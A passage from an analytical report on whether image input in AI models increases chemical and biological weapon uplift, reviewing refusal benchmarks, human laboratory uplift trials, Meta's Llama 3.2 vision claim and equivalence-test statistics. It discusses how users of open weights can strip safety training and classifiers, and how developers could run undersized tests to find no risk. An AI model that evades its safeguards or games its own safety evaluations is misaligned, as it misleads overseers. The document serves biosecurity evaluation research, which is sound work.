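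The company covers biology more directly in another set of tests, which use adversarial prompts to try to defeat the model's safety training. It reports high refusal rates for Astra in biology, violence and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention images in its account of those tests. The published results offer evidence about images and about biology, but little about biological requests that contain images.

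SecureBio's BioTIER has a similar limitation, in that SecureBio doesn't report separate results for text and images. It contains 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer, because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, while the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk ones. An image version would also have to include harmless laboratory photographs, to check that the model doesn't refuse requests just because they show ordinary items such as culture dishes.

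Developers can also run a separate classifier alongside the model. In conversations that include an image, Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta released in 2024, can check the user's request, the model's response or both. Its categories of harm include chemical and biological weapons. In Meta's own tests, it identified harmful responses better than harmful requests.

A harmful response usually states the dangerous information in words, but to judge a request that includes an image, a classifier has to understand the picture, the text and how they relate. When a developer adds image input, checks on responses are likely to carry over better than checks on requests, since the model still answers in text. They may fail if the answer looks harmless without the picture it refers to.

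Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without images in *MSTS*, a safety test with 400 prompts across 40 categories of harm. Each prompt combines a short text with an image, and the unsafe meaning is clear only from the two together. Models were safer when they received text-only equivalents of these prompts. *MSTS* covers harms in general, so it doesn't give a separate refusal rate for biological or chemical requests.

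The researchers also found that some models avoided harmful answers because they failed to understand the image, and gave irrelevant or confused answers instead. A developer that counts such answers as successes will overestimate its safeguards, and a later model with better vision may be less safe even if it is just as willing to refuse. Testers can detect this problem by recording whether the model understood the request as well as whether its answer was safe.

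## Laboratory trials with people

A beginner may not know what to ask a model or how to carry out its advice, so benchmark scores alone can't measure uplift. Researchers have to give some people the model and others only the resources they would use without it, then compare how far each group gets.

People using a language model can score lower than the model does alone. On VCT, biology novices using language models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about half of what the latest models score alone. The novices probably used older models, which would explain some of the gap. But Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found that models often outscored the novices using them. Those novices were still 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

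The novices in that study worked on computers, so their results don't show how they would have done in a laboratory.

### The GPT-4 study of written tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 100 participants. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned participants within each half to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. Outside experts graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

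With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with about 25 people in each condition, the study could have detected only very large effects. Access to the model didn't save time either.

Refusals could account for some of the experts' larger gains, because the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions and the students did not. OpenAI also suspected that the completeness scores partly reflected the model's tendency to write long answers.

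The study offers no evidence about vision, because participants exchanged only text with the model. It doesn't show whether anyone could have carried out what they wrote. (Meta's uplift study of Llama 3.1, which the next section covers, also concerned a text-only model.)

### The Los Alamos project

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced a study meant to fill both gaps. OpenAI (2024) planned to measure how much GPT-4o's vision and voice helped people with physical laboratory work. Someone who didn't recognise a piece of equipment could show it to the camera and ask about it, instead of describing it in writing. The tasks would be standard and safe, such as growing cells, as a stand-in for more complex work that people could misuse. OpenAI said both experts and novices would take part, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024)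 mentioned only experts. According to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*, the initial experiment would involve engineering *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin.

A year later, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reported that non-experts guided by AI had learned to engineer insulin-producing *E. coli* and purify the insulin. It presented this as a sign that AI can raise novices' skills, but did not report the number of participants, a control group or an effect size.

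*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with ten Los Alamos employees who had no experience of laboratory biology. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups of five. Both groups had the internet, and one also had ChatGPT running o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The work took about three days, and anyone who failed could try again. The target was proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin, and the researchers tested the samples for it. They don't report that anyone purified insulin.

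| Result | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Test confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Seven people finished within two attempts, so the groups could not tie, and a lead of one person was the smallest possible. The ChatGPT group did better on first attempts, but it would have done at least this well about a quarter of the time even if the model made no difference. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, sometimes with writing a prompt, so the results don't show what either group could have done unaided. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it was too small to give statistically significant results.

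The ChatGPT group in this comparison used text prompts. While designing the study, the researchers had asked volunteers to try a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, expecting untrained people to prefer it. Most found it distracting and ended up relying on written instructions. Some disliked the voice or the frequent questions, and some struggled to show their workspace on camera. The advice about equipment was also poor, and instructions to press a nonexistent red button were so common that the researchers named this the "red-button" problem.

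These observations are useful warnings about an early product, but they don't measure the effect of vision. The researchers changed both the model and the interface, so o1 may have worked better because it reasoned more carefully rather than because people no longer had to point a camera. The paper gives no success rates for the video version and no results for experts. The project was meant to test a model's vision, but it produced a small comparison between a text chatbot and the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision, video and voice to be essential to an AI assistant for people with few laboratory skills.

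### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Their only instruction was safety training and a course on using language models that everyone took beforehand.

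Three core tasks represented the main skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

The success rates for individual tasks below are from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the ratios and 95% intervals are from Hong and colleagues. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

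| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

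Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average, and its members tended to get further through every task. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model that they chose after the trial, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the study with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The trial makes a fivefold uplift unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

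It is weaker evidence about current models. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks, and *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reports the findings on DNA assembly. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt, and four others used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count of 56 people with the right materials.

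People could choose the DNA pieces entirely on a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about which to choose. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Photographs of the bench can't fix an experiment that starts with the wrong DNA, so image input may have had little chance to help in 2025. As written advice improves, more beginners should reach the stages where a photograph could be useful.

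### Did photographs help?

Participants in the AI group could send images to the models. The researchers gave them smartphones as well as laptops, and the course beforehand covered image tools. At least 60% uploaded an image. The share may be higher because the researchers couldn't count images sent to Claude.

Hong and colleagues checked whether people in the AI group who uploaded more images were more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyze this way. They found almost no relationship. For each standard deviation increase in the number of images, the odds of success were 0.95 times as high, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 1.52.

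This doesn't show that the images were useless, because participants chose how many to send. Someone whose cells are dying has more reason to photograph them than someone whose cells are thriving, so images could help everyone who sent them and still show no link with success. If the most diligent people took the most photographs, images could instead look more helpful than they were. Counting uploads also gives a blurred screenshot the same weight as a clear picture of a failing culture.

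Image understanding could plausibly help with cell culture, since people judge the health of cells partly by looking at them. The AI group also had its largest lead in percentage points on this task. But everyone in that group had both text and images, so the trial can't show how much of the lead came from each.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may work better than text for teaching skills such as keeping cells free of contamination. If so, beginners partly need to see someone else do the task correctly. Image input lets beginners show the model their own work but doesn't give them a demonstration, so it helps more with diagnosing a problem than with learning a movement.

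In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial reports that 40% of participants never uploaded an image and that more data will probably be needed to know whether doing so helps. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still describes the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed, and no published trial isolates the effect of vision.

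### A trial that would isolate vision

Such a trial would need three randomly assigned groups. One would have only the internet, another would also have a model restricted to text, and the last would have the same model with image input switched on. Researchers could then make these comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Text group − internet group | Uplift from the model without vision |
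| Image group − text group | Uplift that vision adds |
| Image group − internet group | Total uplift |

The text group would use the new model with its image input off, so comparing the text and image groups wouldn't show any change in text ability. Unless the developer had frozen the language weights, the researchers would need a fourth group with the old model, or separate text-only tests.

The groups must not differ in any other way. Everyone should have the same number of hours, the same phone for keeping records and the same amount of training. If only the image group learned to inspect and record its samples carefully, that habit alone could improve its results, so the text group should spend the same amount of time practising written descriptions. The model also has to stay the same throughout, unlike in the Active Site trial, where participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28.

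Researchers would also have to decide which other tools to allow. Active Site let its internet group use image search, partly so people could look up equipment they didn't recognise. Allowing image search in every group makes sense if the trial is meant to measure what vision adds to tools people already have. Other vision-language models are a harder decision. If the text group can use one, the trial no longer compares vision with no vision, but if researchers block them all, they may overstate the uplift from one more such model.

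Comparing results across steps could help researchers check whether image understanding caused a difference between the groups. Vision should help most with steps that people judge by eye, and hardly at all with choosing a DNA sequence on a computer. If the image group did better by the same amount on both kinds of step, the researchers should suspect that the groups differed in some other way.

### Numbers, cameras and stand-in tasks

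A trial would need many participants to detect a modest effect. If 69% of the text group succeeded at cell culture, as in Active Site's AI group, and image input raised that to 79%, the trial would need about 300 people in both the text group and the image group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be roughly four times the size of Active Site's.

The trial needs even more people if some beginners don't use the camera. If 40% of the image group never send a picture and the rest gain the same ten points, the average gain is six points, and each group needs almost 900 people. Comparing only the people who sent pictures with the text group would bring back the bias in Active Site's upload counts, because those people chose to send pictures.

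Researchers could instead ask the image group to send a photograph at set points and the text group to send a description at the same points. This would measure how much vision can help people who use it regularly, whereas leaving participants to their own habits measures how much it helps typical beginners. The scheduled version is probably more informative for a safety decision, because someone determined to succeed has months to learn that the camera is useful.

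Recruiting hundreds of people is feasible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study whose organisers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 teams of non-specialists, working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. They used three groups and tried to give each a similar mix of experience with language models. A laboratory trial would also need bench space, materials and safety supervision for every participant.

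Researchers can learn more from each participant by choosing tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. At Los Alamos, most of the control group finished, which left little room for a model to help. In the Active Site trial, so few people completed the core tasks that one or two successes could change the result. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a procedure into independent parts, so that someone who fails early can still attempt the later ones. A trial of image understanding could give everyone the same harmless but contaminated culture to diagnose, which would take minutes instead of weeks.

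Even well-designed tasks are stand-ins for the dangerous work, which ethics and safety rule out, and they omit much of what makes that work hard. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and let people attempt the tasks separately, so participants never had to obtain materials or join the stages into one project. Vision might matter more in an improvised laboratory with unfamiliar equipment, or less if the decisive problems there aren't visible. Both laboratory trials concerned biology, so finding out whether photographs help a beginner with chemical work would require a trial with ordinary chemistry tasks.

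The results of a single trial also become outdated quickly. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out during the trial. METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether benchmarks predict real uplift, and relying on the benchmarks in between. It limits this proposal to releases that, unlike publishing a model's weights, a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards later.

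Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest another way to keep a trial useful for longer, which is to turn the points where AI helped into test questions for later models. A three-group trial would be well suited to this because the image group would provide real beginners' photographs, and the text group would provide the beginners' descriptions that existing benchmarks lack.

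## Meta's finding that vision did not matter for Llama 3.2

When Meta released its two Llama 3.2 vision models in September 2024, no published trial had measured what image input adds to a person's laboratory work. Meta used one sentence of its Hugging Face model card, a public summary of the models and their tests, to address whether image input made the models more dangerous. It wrote that it had run "additional targeted evaluations" and concluded that image understanding was unlikely to have given Llama 3.2 greater "scientific capabilities" than Llama 3.1.

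### What Meta claimed

Meta's claim compares Llama 3.2's capabilities with those of one earlier family of text-only models. It doesn't cover how much Llama 3.2 would help a person, or how dangerous the models are overall. A new model can add no risk and still be dangerous if its predecessor already was, so Meta's case that the overall risk was low depends on its tests of Llama 3.1.

Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's own results. The larger vision model, with about 90 billion parameters, scored 92.3% on AI2 Diagram, a test of understanding scientific diagrams. Llama 3.1 can't process images. It could probably answer some of the questions from their wording, but is unlikely to come close to 92%.

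Meta presumably meant something narrower, perhaps only the scientific skills needed to make a weapon, or an increase over what a user could get by describing the image to Llama 3.1. Testing the first would require specialised questions, and testing the second would require a control that replaces the image with a description. Meta doesn't define "scientific capabilities", so readers can't tell which it meant.

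Meta also doesn't specify which Llama 3.1 model it used for comparison. According to its guide *Llama 3.2*, the vision models are functionally the same as the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters when they receive only text. Comparing each vision model with its text-only counterpart would isolate the effect of vision. But a comparison with the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, would make it easier to find no increase in risk, because that model's greater knowledge could make up for its inability to process images.

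### The uplift study of Llama 3.1

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 family, describes the study behind Meta's view that the text models posed little risk. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams were made up of low-skill people with no formal training, and the others of moderate-skill people with some training and practical experience in science or operations.

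The control teams had only the internet, while the other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of scientific papers Meta had loaded in advance. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then graded each plan for four stages of an attack, on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts compare their judgements and can revise them. Meta combined the grades into one score per plan.

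Meta found no significant uplift from the models overall, from the 70-billion-parameter or 405-billion-parameter model alone, or in the chemical or biological scenarios alone. After discussing the results with experts, it concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

A non-significant result can mean that the models helped very little or that the study was too small to detect their help. Meta says a preliminary study showed that its sample was large enough, but it doesn't publish the number of participants or the smallest effect the study could have detected. Because people worked in pairs, the study produced half as many plans as it had participants. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, in which 100 people worked alone, could have detected only very large effects.

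Other studies from that period reached similar results. A December 2024 review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reports that every study with an internet-only comparison, including a 45-person study by RAND, had found no significant increase in risk. Their agreement makes a very large effect unlikely, but studies this small can all miss a moderate one.

Meta's study measured planning on paper with Llama 3.1, which couldn't accept images, so it supports the later claim about vision only indirectly. If the text models were far from being useful to an attacker, a small gain from vision would be unlikely to make them useful.

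### Why the finding is plausible

The best evidence for Meta's finding is the way it built the models. Meta attached an adapter to Llama 3.1 and kept the language weights frozen, which guarantees that answers to text-only prompts stay the same. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the same approach in earlier vision experiments. During fine-tuning, Meta swapped in the language weights of the finished assistant and froze those too. Text ability therefore did not change, and only the gain from images remained in question.

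That gain could still have been considerable, because the vision parts were large and could store knowledge. The 90-billion-parameter model is nearly 19 billion parameters larger than its text-only counterpart, and Meta trained it on 6 billion image-text pairs. Meta's launch post, also titled *Llama 3.2*, says one stage of this training used "knowledge-enhanced" pairs.

The published image scores suggest that the models were only moderately good at college-level problems that involve pictures. These are some of the results from the model card:

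| Test | Smaller model (11 billion) | Larger model (90 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| AI2 Diagram (scientific diagrams) | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| MMMU (college-level problems in 30 disciplines) | 50.7 | 60.3 |
| MMMU-Pro, Standard (a harder version with ten answer choices) | 33.0 | 45.2 |
| MMMU-Pro, Vision (the question is part of the picture) | 23.7 | 33.8 |

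The Llama 3 paper reports MMMU scores of 69.1% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The larger Llama model lost another 11 points on MMMU-Pro when it had to read the question from the picture.

Both models did best on diagrams, documents and charts, which a user can often replace with text. They did much worse on images that are harder to describe, such as the microscopy images in Burgess and colleagues' questions. The larger model also struggled to extract data from scientific papers in Alampara and colleagues' tests.

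The models also couldn't call software tools when a request included an image. They therefore had no built-in way to crop and measure pictures, an ability that greatly improved some later models' scores on laboratory images. For these reasons, vision plausibly added little for someone trying to make a weapon with Llama 3.2 in 2024, especially someone who could describe what they saw.

### What Meta did not publish

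The model card gives too little detail for a reader to judge how thorough Meta's evaluations were. It doesn't identify the tests or state how many questions or people they involved. It gives no scores for either model and doesn't specify the largest increase that Meta would have counted as unimportant. It also doesn't state whether Llama 3.1 received a description in place of each image or nothing, or how Meta dealt with refusals.

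The missing sample size alone could determine whether Meta's finding is weak or strong evidence. Suppose Meta gave each model 100 questions and both got about half of them right. A difference of up to 14 points between their scores could then be due to chance, or somewhat less if the models tended to get the same questions right. Finding no increase would therefore not rule out a large benefit from vision. The same result from several thousand questions would be much stronger evidence.

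The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that even a weak study can be informative when its developer publishes the details. Beam's developer tested whether a version of the model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. The report says that only 20 people took part, that experts graded the plans on 14 weighted indicators, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It also says that one person in the Kimi group accounted for about 85% of that group's combined score, so readers can see that the comparison between the groups is fragile.

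Outsiders can't check Meta's evaluations, but they can test its conclusion, because the weights of both Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1 are public. The comparison would be unusually clean because Meta froze the language model when it added vision, so the two models treat plain text identically. A researcher with access to the Virology Capabilities Test could give Llama 3.2 the questions with their pictures, then without them, and then with written descriptions in their place. The scores on the two text-only versions would also show what Llama 3.1 could do.

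### Why Meta did not repeat its cyberattack tests

For cyberattacks, Meta relied instead on an earlier uplift study of Llama 3.1, which it cited in the same card. The study involved 62 Meta staff, half of them experts in attacking computer systems, and found that the model gave no significant benefit over the internet alone. Meta argued that these results still applied to Llama 3.2 because vision is "not generally germane" to cyber uplift.

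This argument involves no new data, but readers can assess it themselves. Hackers work mostly with code and commands, which are already text, and the frozen weights mean that the model handles that text as before. A critic could ask how much exceptions matter, such as reading a screenshot or a network diagram.

Meta evidently thought the same argument was too weak for chemistry and biology, where scientists constantly interpret images. It was right to run new evaluations, but it published only the conclusion, so readers have less to examine in the area where vision was more likely to matter.

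### Further training by other people

Meta's finding covers the models as released, but the licence allows others to modify the weights. Meta also released both base and instruction-tuned versions so that developers could fine-tune them.

Further training could weaken each reason for thinking vision added little. If someone trains the language weights, the guarantee about text no longer holds. Training on specialist images could also make the vision parts much better at science, as the earlier comparison of microscopy encoders suggests.

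Such training can take little computing compared with the work Meta had already done. The two main stages of training the larger vision model took 1.77 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, while Meta's own fine-tuning took about 5,100 hours, or 0.3% as much. A skilled group could have attached an image encoder to Llama 3.1 without Meta's help, since those weights were already public, but Llama 3.2 saved such a group most of the computing.

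Meta also can't reverse the release. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* pointed out in November 2024 that companies with private weights can ban a user or fix a newly discovered weakness. Meta can't do either for downloaded copies, and users who run their own copy can also remove the safety training or leave out the separate classifiers. An evaluation of the finished model with its refusals intact would therefore have underestimated what some users could get from it.

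### Llama 4 and the Muse models

Llama 4 (2025) was trained on text and images together, so the argument from frozen weights no longer applied. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) gives Llama 4 Maverick's scores on biological tests as a comparison for Muse Spark, which is also natively multimodal. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives scores for an updated model.

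| Model | VCT | Molecular biology test | Human pathogen test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.1% | 41.2% | 44.9% |
| Muse Spark | 49.7% | 54.4% | 55.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.0% | 53.2% | 61.9% |

The VCT scores probably cover the questions with images, because Meta's figure for GPT-5.5 (52.1%) almost matches SecureBio's on the full test. The other two tests are text only. From Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark, the VCT score rose by 23.6 points, about twice as much as either of the other scores. Better vision could explain part of that difference, but so could better knowledge of virology. From Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1, the largest rise was on the human pathogen test, where vision can't have helped directly.

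The chemical and biological sections of the two Muse reports don't separate questions with images from those without. Meta judged each model as a whole against the "high risk" threshold in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which a model meets if it could contribute substantially to certain catastrophic scenarios. Meta couldn't rule this out for Muse Spark before adding safeguards. It assessed the remaining risk with safeguards as "moderate or lower", and reached the same conclusions about Muse Spark 1.1.

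Meta's evidence for Muse Spark included 15 tasks on obstacles to making chemical weapons and 16 on obstacles to making biological weapons. Muse Spark's answers earned at least half of the available points, the threshold for "possibly enabling", on 10 of the chemical tasks and 8 of the biological ones. Meta ran these tasks without tools and considers the results a lower limit. It doesn't mention images in its description of the tasks.

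Judging the whole model requires no text-only baseline and covers absolute risk, which the Llama 3.2 finding did not. It also lets Meta require safeguards without knowing how much vision contributed. But those safeguards have to work when a request contains a picture, and there is less evidence that they do. When Meta used VCT to check whether its assistant, Meta AI, refuses dangerous virology questions, the assistant refused 86.7% of them, but all 63 questions came from the text-only part of the test.

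*Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark, unlike Llama, is proprietary. Meta therefore assumed that users have no access to the weights, which would not have been true for Llama 3.2, and left malicious fine-tuning out of its Muse Spark assessment.

Meta now publishes far more about its testing than it did in 2024 and has promised that its safety reports will cover results, the reasons for releasing a model, and the limitations of its tests. Its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, accept images, video and audio as well as text. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta again couldn't rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. Meta's October announcement, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), said that a full report with additional safety evaluations would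 follow.

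## When a developer can conclude that added vision is unlikely to matter

Meta published its conclusion about Llama 3.2's vision but little of the reasoning behind it. A developer could defend such a conclusion by showing that adding vision left the model's text ability unchanged, that the model reads the relevant images too poorly to help, that a controlled test rules out a meaningful increase, or that people can already get the same help from another model. Each of these grounds fails in some circumstances, and most can stop being true after release.

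### The design leaves text ability unchanged

Adding vision through an adapter while keeping the language model frozen guarantees that its answers to plain text won't change, which no test score could establish with the same certainty. But this doesn't limit how much the model could gain from images, so the developer needs separate grounds for concluding that image inputs are unlikely to matter.

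For a claim about uplift, the frozen weights also have to belong to a model that people could already use. Suppose a company attaches a vision adapter to a stronger text model that it never released. The vision model's text answers match those of the private model, but the public gets image understanding and better text answers at the same time.

### The model reads the relevant images too poorly

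OpenAI used this reasoning in 2023, when it judged GPT-4 with vision too unreliable to identify dangerous compounds. Some recent evidence still supports the reasoning. In VIALS, the test built from biotechnology companies' everyday images, the best models answered 26.5% of the questions correctly without software tools.

Even a model that is right only a quarter of the time may save a person days if they can test its suggestions with little time or money. Four suggestions, each with a 26.5% chance of being right, would include at least one correct suggestion 71% of the time if the errors were independent. Errors about the same picture usually aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. When mistakes are hard to notice or take a lot of time or money to fix, unreliable advice could set the person back.

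A bigger problem is that users can improve on the model they receive. Software tools more than doubled Claude Opus 5's score on VIALS, and an encoder trained on microscope images far outperformed general-purpose encoders. A developer that concludes vision is unlikely to matter because its model reads images poorly should test the best set-up its users could build, and treat the conclusion as temporary. Poor image reading is also a weak reason to publish a model's weights, because users may later overcome it and publication can't be undone.

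### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A developer can also test the old and new models on the same questions and report that it found no significant difference. A significance test assumes that the two models are equally good, and rejects that assumption only if the results would be surprising if it were true. With few questions, even a large gain wouldn't be very surprising, so the test can miss a real improvement.

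Suppose a new model and an old one answer the same 100 questions. Only the new model is right on 14 of them, and only the old model is right on 6. The new model scores 8 points higher, but the usual test finds no significant difference. Asking fewer questions makes a real difference harder to detect, which gives a developer hoping to find none a reason to run a small test.

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The developer first fixes an equivalence margin, the largest increase that would still count as not mattering. It then assumes that the new model is better by at least that much, and has to collect enough evidence to reject the assumption. A small or noisy test now counts against the developer. (A full equivalence test also rules out a large decrease, but for this purpose only an increase matters.)

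The calculation needs three numbers. Let *d* be the new model's score minus the old model's, *D* the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and *n* the number of questions. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is approximately:

**upper bound = *d* + 1.645 × √((*D* − *d*²) ÷ *n*)**

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much *d* would typically vary from one set of questions to another. Multiplying it by 1.645 leaves about a 5% chance that an unlucky set of questions puts the bound below the true increase. If the bound is below the margin, the new model passes.

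Suppose exactly one of the two models is correct on 20% of the questions, and the new model scores 1 point higher overall. With 300 questions, the standard error is √(0.1999 ÷ 300), or 2.58 points. The upper bound is therefore 1 + 1.645 × 2.58, or about 5.2 points. The table applies the same observed result to tests of different sizes.

| Questions | Standard error | Upper bound | Below a 5-point margin? |
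|---|---|---|---|
| 221 | 3.01 points | 5.9 points | No |
| 300 | 2.58 points | 5.2 points | No |
| 1,000 | 1.41 points | 3.3 points | Yes |

An ordinary significance test would show no difference in any of these rows, but only the last row rules out a 5-point increase. The first row uses the number of questions with images in VCT, the best-known image test in the field. With this result, a developer would need about 340 questions to rule out a 5-point increase, so VCT is too small.

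The new model can also fail by chance. If vision made no difference and the models disagreed on 20% of the questions, the new model would pass a 300-question test only about 61% of the time. Its chance of passing would rise to 80% with about 500 questions and 97% with 1,000. If the margin were 2 points instead of 5, the developer would need about 3,100 questions for an 80% chance of passing.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. In TroubleshootingBench, a model that misunderstands a procedure may get all three questions about it wrong, so the test's 156 questions carry less information than 156 unrelated ones.

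An average can also hide a large gain on one kind of image. If photographs of cultures make up a tenth of the test and the model gains 30 points on them but none elsewhere, the overall score rises by only 3. The developer should apply the margin separately to each kind of image where vision is most likely to help, and require the model to pass on every one. If passing one of five independent tests were enough, a model whose true gain equaled the margin on each would pass about 23% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test.

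The choice of comparison matters as much as the statistics. To support a claim about uplift, the developer should give the old model the best description or transcript a user could supply, for the reasons shown by the controlled experiments on images and descriptions.

### Who sets the margin

The developer has an interest in a wide margin, especially once it has seen the scores. If it sets the margin beforehand, it can't adjust it to fit the results, but it can still choose a generous one.

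European rules leave much of this choice to companies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework that describes and justifies their criteria for accepting a risk. They must finalize the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it.

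The deadline depends on the release date, not the test date, so a company writing its first framework could see its scores before it settles the criteria. The criteria also concern levels of risk, so a company that defines such a level still has to decide how many points on a benchmark would be too many.

An outside evaluator or a regulator could set the margin instead of the developer, or the developer could choose it and submit it to one of them before testing begins. The developer would still know its model best, but it would have to justify the margin to someone with no stake in the release.

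### What five points would mean in the world

Nobody has a reliable way to convert benchmark points into a change in the risk of an attack, partly because the same gain in points can reflect different improvements on different tests. Under VCT's all-or-nothing scoring, a model whose errors are independent can go from 50% to 55% on questions with six statements by improving its accuracy on each statement from 89.1% to only 90.5%. A five-point gain on a test with one answer per question reflects a larger improvement in accuracy.

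The effect on a person's project could be much larger or smaller than the change in score. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, and a beginner completes each one half the time. If help from images raises the success rate of every step to 55%, the beginner becomes 2.6 times as likely to complete all ten, though the chance is still well below 1%. But if the project depends on a material the beginner can't get, a 20-point improvement in reading photographs doesn't make the project any more likely to succeed.

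Anthropic has had difficulty with a related problem, which is ensuring that its tests give warning well before a larger model becomes dangerous. An early version of its policy called for a sixfold buffer for this purpose. In an October 2024 review, kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish that buffer. It couldn't confidently predict any buffer with the techniques it had.

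A more workable approach is to base the margin on the decision it will inform. If a model scores 12 points below the level at which the developer would add safeguards, a 5-point increase would still leave it below that level, but the same margin is too wide for a model that scores 3 points below. This approach works only while the test has a meaningful threshold above the model's score, and VCT no longer has one for leading models. Laboratory trials could help developers set better margins by measuring how beginners' success changes with a model's score, but no published trial has measured this for images.

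### Tests that cannot find a gain

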